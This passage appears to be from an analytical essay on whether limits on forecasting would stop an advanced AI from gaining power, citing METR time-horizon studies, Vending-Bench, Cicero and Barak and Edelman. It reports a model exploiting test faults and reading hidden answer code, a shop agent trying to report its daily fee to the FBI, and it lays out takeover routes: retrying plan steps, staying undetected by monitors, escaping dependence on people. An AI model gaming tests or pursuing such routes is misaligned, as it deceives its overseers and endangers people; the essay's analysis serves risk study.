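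The strongest support for such a claim would be a calculation like the one for pinball, which limits every possible forecaster. Nobody has one for a company or a country. It would also help if very different forecasters all reached the same accuracy and combining their forecasts no longer improved it. AI systems have recently matched human professionals at forecasting world events, but there are signs that combining forecasts still helps a little. The claim would also gain support if forecasts in some field stopped improving despite increasing research effort. Weather forecasting, one of the best-measured fields, is still improving.

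There is some direct evidence that better forecasters can predict politics further ahead. According to Sotala, superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other volunteers were about events 100 days away. So the other volunteers, at least, had missed some regularities that mattered. But results over 300 days are weak evidence about plans for the next decade. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, suspect that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They ask how different the twentieth century would have been if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could have known.

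The claim that little remains to be found also suggests that human progress should soon slow down, which few people who argue from chaos expect. Nor does the claim rule out changing a chaotic system instead of predicting it, as engineers do with feedback control. People may still reasonably disagree about how much regularity is left, but the existence of chaos is no reason to think there is hardly any.

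### Expertise without a master plan

In a 2016 paper, Sotala asks what makes human experts good and whether a machine could have more of it. In Sotala's account, expertise consists mainly of recognising patterns and simulating outcomes. Experts seldom compare every option. A firefighter who recognises an ordinary garage fire knows at once what to do. When a situation is unfamiliar, she imagines what would happen, for example whether attaching a rescue harness in a certain way would injure the person wearing it.

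People learn reliable patterns only if they find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. Sotala cites a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges but little among stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts. An analyst may never learn whether a judgment was correct. Intelligence can't fully replace this feedback, but a machine could get much more of it from old records. Chess players improve by covering up a grandmaster's next move, guessing it and then looking. A machine could do the same with millions of past negotiations or business decisions, though it still wouldn't learn what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

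Klein estimated that people can handle only about three causes and six steps when they simulate events in their heads. He described an economist who used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to forecast what would happen when Poland switched to a market economy. The forecast was fairly good, but unemployment rose more slowly than the economist expected because the government was reluctant to close factories. Sotala suggests that a machine could simulate many more causes together, and add a missing one, such as the government's reluctance, as soon as a forecast went wrong. But more causes don't always produce better forecasts. The contest to predict children's lives supplied thousands of variables, and using them improved accuracy very little over a model with four.

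Sotala also notes that skill can help even when outcomes are very uncertain. A good poker player can't predict who will win the next hand but will probably be ahead by the end of the night. Someone who fails to foresee a shock may still be good at predicting what follows it. Before September 2001, hardly anyone expected the attacks on New York and Washington. Afterwards, a good forecaster could have made useful predictions about whether the United States would threaten the Taliban and whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

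Sotala concludes that an AI couldn't plan for every possibility in advance, but wouldn't have to, because it could learn and adapt faster than its opponents. A chess expert likewise beats a novice without working out the whole game before the first move. DeepMind's AlphaGo trained for perhaps a year before it defeated Lee Sedol at Go, while Lee had played professionally for about 20 years. In a situation that was new to everyone, learning 20 times faster could matter more than any forecast.

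Barak and Edelman may be right that nobody can calculate a good ten-year strategy in advance, but an AI that is better at each stage could still end up far ahead. This is the most serious problem for their conclusion.

### How long a task can an AI agent complete?

In 2022 nobody could test these ideas on AI systems that worked alone for long periods. Now researchers can, at least in part. The best-known measure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It gives an AI agent many tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve that can be written as

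P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b),

where T is the time a human would need and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when T equals h, so h is called its 50 percent time horizon. If b is 1, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours would succeed on about 80 percent of 10-hour tasks but only 2 percent of tasks that take a person a year.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who were new to the project, and someone who knew it well would often need less time.

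Horizons have grown quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in 2025. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this guess was much too low. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would reach a full year of human work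 in about 20 months.

The exact lengths are much less certain than the trend. Plausible values for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were hard enough to test it. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest and estimated the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

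Some agents also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it found hidden code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

### Coding is easier to learn than judgment

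Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models have improved. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

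Ordinary work is also harder for agents than METR's tidy tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's own estimates of how often agents completed its research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the work when monitoring training runs but only 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models for users, and that OpenAI still considers people central to its research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete at an 80 percent success rate. The figure was about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, while estimates based on METR's chart were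 33 times as long, or nearly 9 hours. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI, in which none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Barak and Edelman predicted this pattern fairly well. They wrote that goals that can be graded soon suit the way developers train AI, and the models have improved most in coding and mathematics. But this seems to be a result of the training rather than of any limit on prediction. METR's staff can tell a useful test from a useless one, so good judgment about this is possible. The models were behind people, so they have room to improve.

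Task length is also different from how far ahead a plan must look. A programmer on a week-long task can run the code every few minutes and correct mistakes, while a company may wait years to learn whether its strategy worked. METR's results therefore show that agents can stay on track through a long task, but not that they can foresee what rivals or voters will do next year.

### Shops and strategy games

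Running a business is a closer test. In early 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. But its results varied greatly. In bad runs, models lost track of orders or treated goods as delivered when they hadn't arrived, and then failed to recover. One called the daily fee a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Running out of memory didn't seem to cause these breakdowns.

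Later that year, Anthropic let a newer version of Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude sold goods below cost, let staff talk it into discounts and lost money, although Anthropic reported better results in a second phase. Nothing in this business required a long forecast, and an ordinary shopkeeper who checked the cost of each item would have avoided most of the losses. The models in these tests are now old, and agents that can do a week of programming may no longer make such mistakes. But the general models that traded with real money in early 2026 still lost much of it.

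Strategy games show that a machine can do well over many moves against people it can't fully predict. In 2022 researchers at Meta described Cicero, a system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and move at the same time. Over 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game. It predicted what the other players would do next, chose its moves and negotiated accordingly, and planned again after each turn. This is the kind of adaptive play that Sotala described, but Diplomacy has fixed rules and a small board, so Cicero's results are weak evidence about real politics.

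### Would such a system have long-term goals?

Barak and Edelman give a separate reason to worry less, based on how developers train AI. A system that gets a reward only after a long series of actions will rarely learn anything. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the system gets through 100 steps 37 percent of the time and 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to reward short tasks, and a system trained this way has no obvious reason to develop goals beyond its current task.

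They give the example of an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a poor score, and then score well on every later task. But if its training rewards each task separately, it never learns to make that sacrifice. Early language models behaved similarly. After a long run of the word "blah", the next word is very easy to predict, so a model that wanted the best total score might have started repeating it. The models didn't do this, because training had rewarded each prediction separately.

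The calculation about dead ends assumes that the system learns nothing along the way. In coding, it can get useful feedback at every stage, which may be one reason developers have trained agents on much longer tasks than seemed likely in 2022. The cheating that METR found fits Barak and Edelman's picture, because the model was trying to get a good score on a single task. But the protection that short tasks provide weakens as developers reward longer ones. Barak and Edelman also acknowledge that training on short tasks might produce long-term goals by accident, though they think avoiding this would be easier than giving a long-term planner the right goals.

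### Which dangers depend on long forecasts?

The ways people have imagined an AI gaining power require very different amounts of prediction. AI Impacts describes an extreme case in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, and this starts a chain of events, too complicated for anyone to follow, that ends in catastrophe. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on something chaotic.

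A plan like this would probably fail even if each step were very reliable. If each of 30 steps had a 90 percent chance of going as intended, the whole plan would work only 4 percent of the time. But if the AI could see what happened and make up to three independent attempts at each step, each step would succeed 99.9 percent of the time and the whole plan 97 percent. So chaos rules out the hidden chain of consequences, but the AI could still reach the same goal through persistent effort.

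Other routes to power need much less foresight:

| Source of advantage | What the AI would have to predict | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| A long chain of subtle manipulations | The exact reactions of particular people, many steps ahead | Chaos makes this impossible |
| Speed | What will happen before its next move | Slow machines, laboratories and institutions |
| Many copies | Which tasks to divide up and how to check the results | The cost of computing, and mistakes that all copies share |
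| New technology | How materials or software behave under stable rules | Experiments and factories |
| Many small edges | Average results | Rivals who adapt |

A faster system can rely on shorter forecasts. If errors double every day, a forecast's error grows 128-fold between weekly responses but only doubles between daily ones. AI Impacts lists quick reactions among the ways a machine could beat people at pinball, even though it couldn't predict the ball much further ahead than they can.

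Running many copies of an AI helps most with work that they can divide up and check, and less when every copy fails for the same reason. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand copies would also have failed the tasks where it always failed, unless they tried different methods. Copies also cost money, and Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents.

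New technology may be the most important item in the table, because it can change a contest without anyone having to forecast how people will behave. Engineers who understood boilers and hulls could build the first steamships without predicting the politics of the countries whose sailing fleets became outdated. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very good at hacking, research and engineering, but they class these as skills of employees, not leaders. People facing an AI with much better technology than theirs would still have little reason to feel safe, even if its grand strategy was mediocre.

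Influence over large groups also needs only averages, as the experiments on persuasion suggest.

### What could hold it back

Barak and Edelman's main safeguard is that defenders would have powerful AI too. For example, AI could help programmers prove mathematically that important software does what its designers intended, which would block many attacks, whoever the attacker was. Other systems could watch for suspicious behaviour. Retrying failed steps makes long plans much more reliable, but it also gives defenders more chances to notice. If one in five failures in the 30-step plan exposed the plan, the chance of finishing undetected would fall from 97 percent to about 51 percent.

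Better tools make people more productive. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program with help from an AI model. Those who used Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This suggests defenders would be at a serious disadvantage if the hostile AI were a generation ahead of their own.

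People may also slow their tools down. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of humans and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but major contests for such teams seem to have ended once the programs became so strong that the human added nothing. If the same happened in computer security, defenders would have to let AI make decisions without waiting for human approval. They would then depend on AI systems that might share the attacker's faults, or even its goals.

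Amodei's account of the limits on intelligence suggests that slow experiments would also hold back a superintelligence. The best evidence on how much comes from AI research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the findings properly.

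The researcher Tom Davidson had wondered whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel out the benefit of extra AI researchers. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he says the doubling rules out the strongest versions of this idea, though the shortage might still matter later. The speed-up came from doing many short pieces of research faster, where Barak and Edelman expected AI to be strongest, and didn't require anyone to foresee events years away.

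Computer research needs little beyond chips and electricity, but most other kinds of power depend on things that take time to build. An AI runs in data centres that people supply with electricity, cooling and replacement parts. If it harmed those people too early, it would soon stop working, however well it could plan. To escape this dependence, it would need either loyal human helpers or enough robots to run power stations, mines and chip factories. Building the robots could take years, during which people might notice and stop it. But if companies were already automating their factories to save money, the AI could openly help them and wait, without needing to predict which company would finish first.
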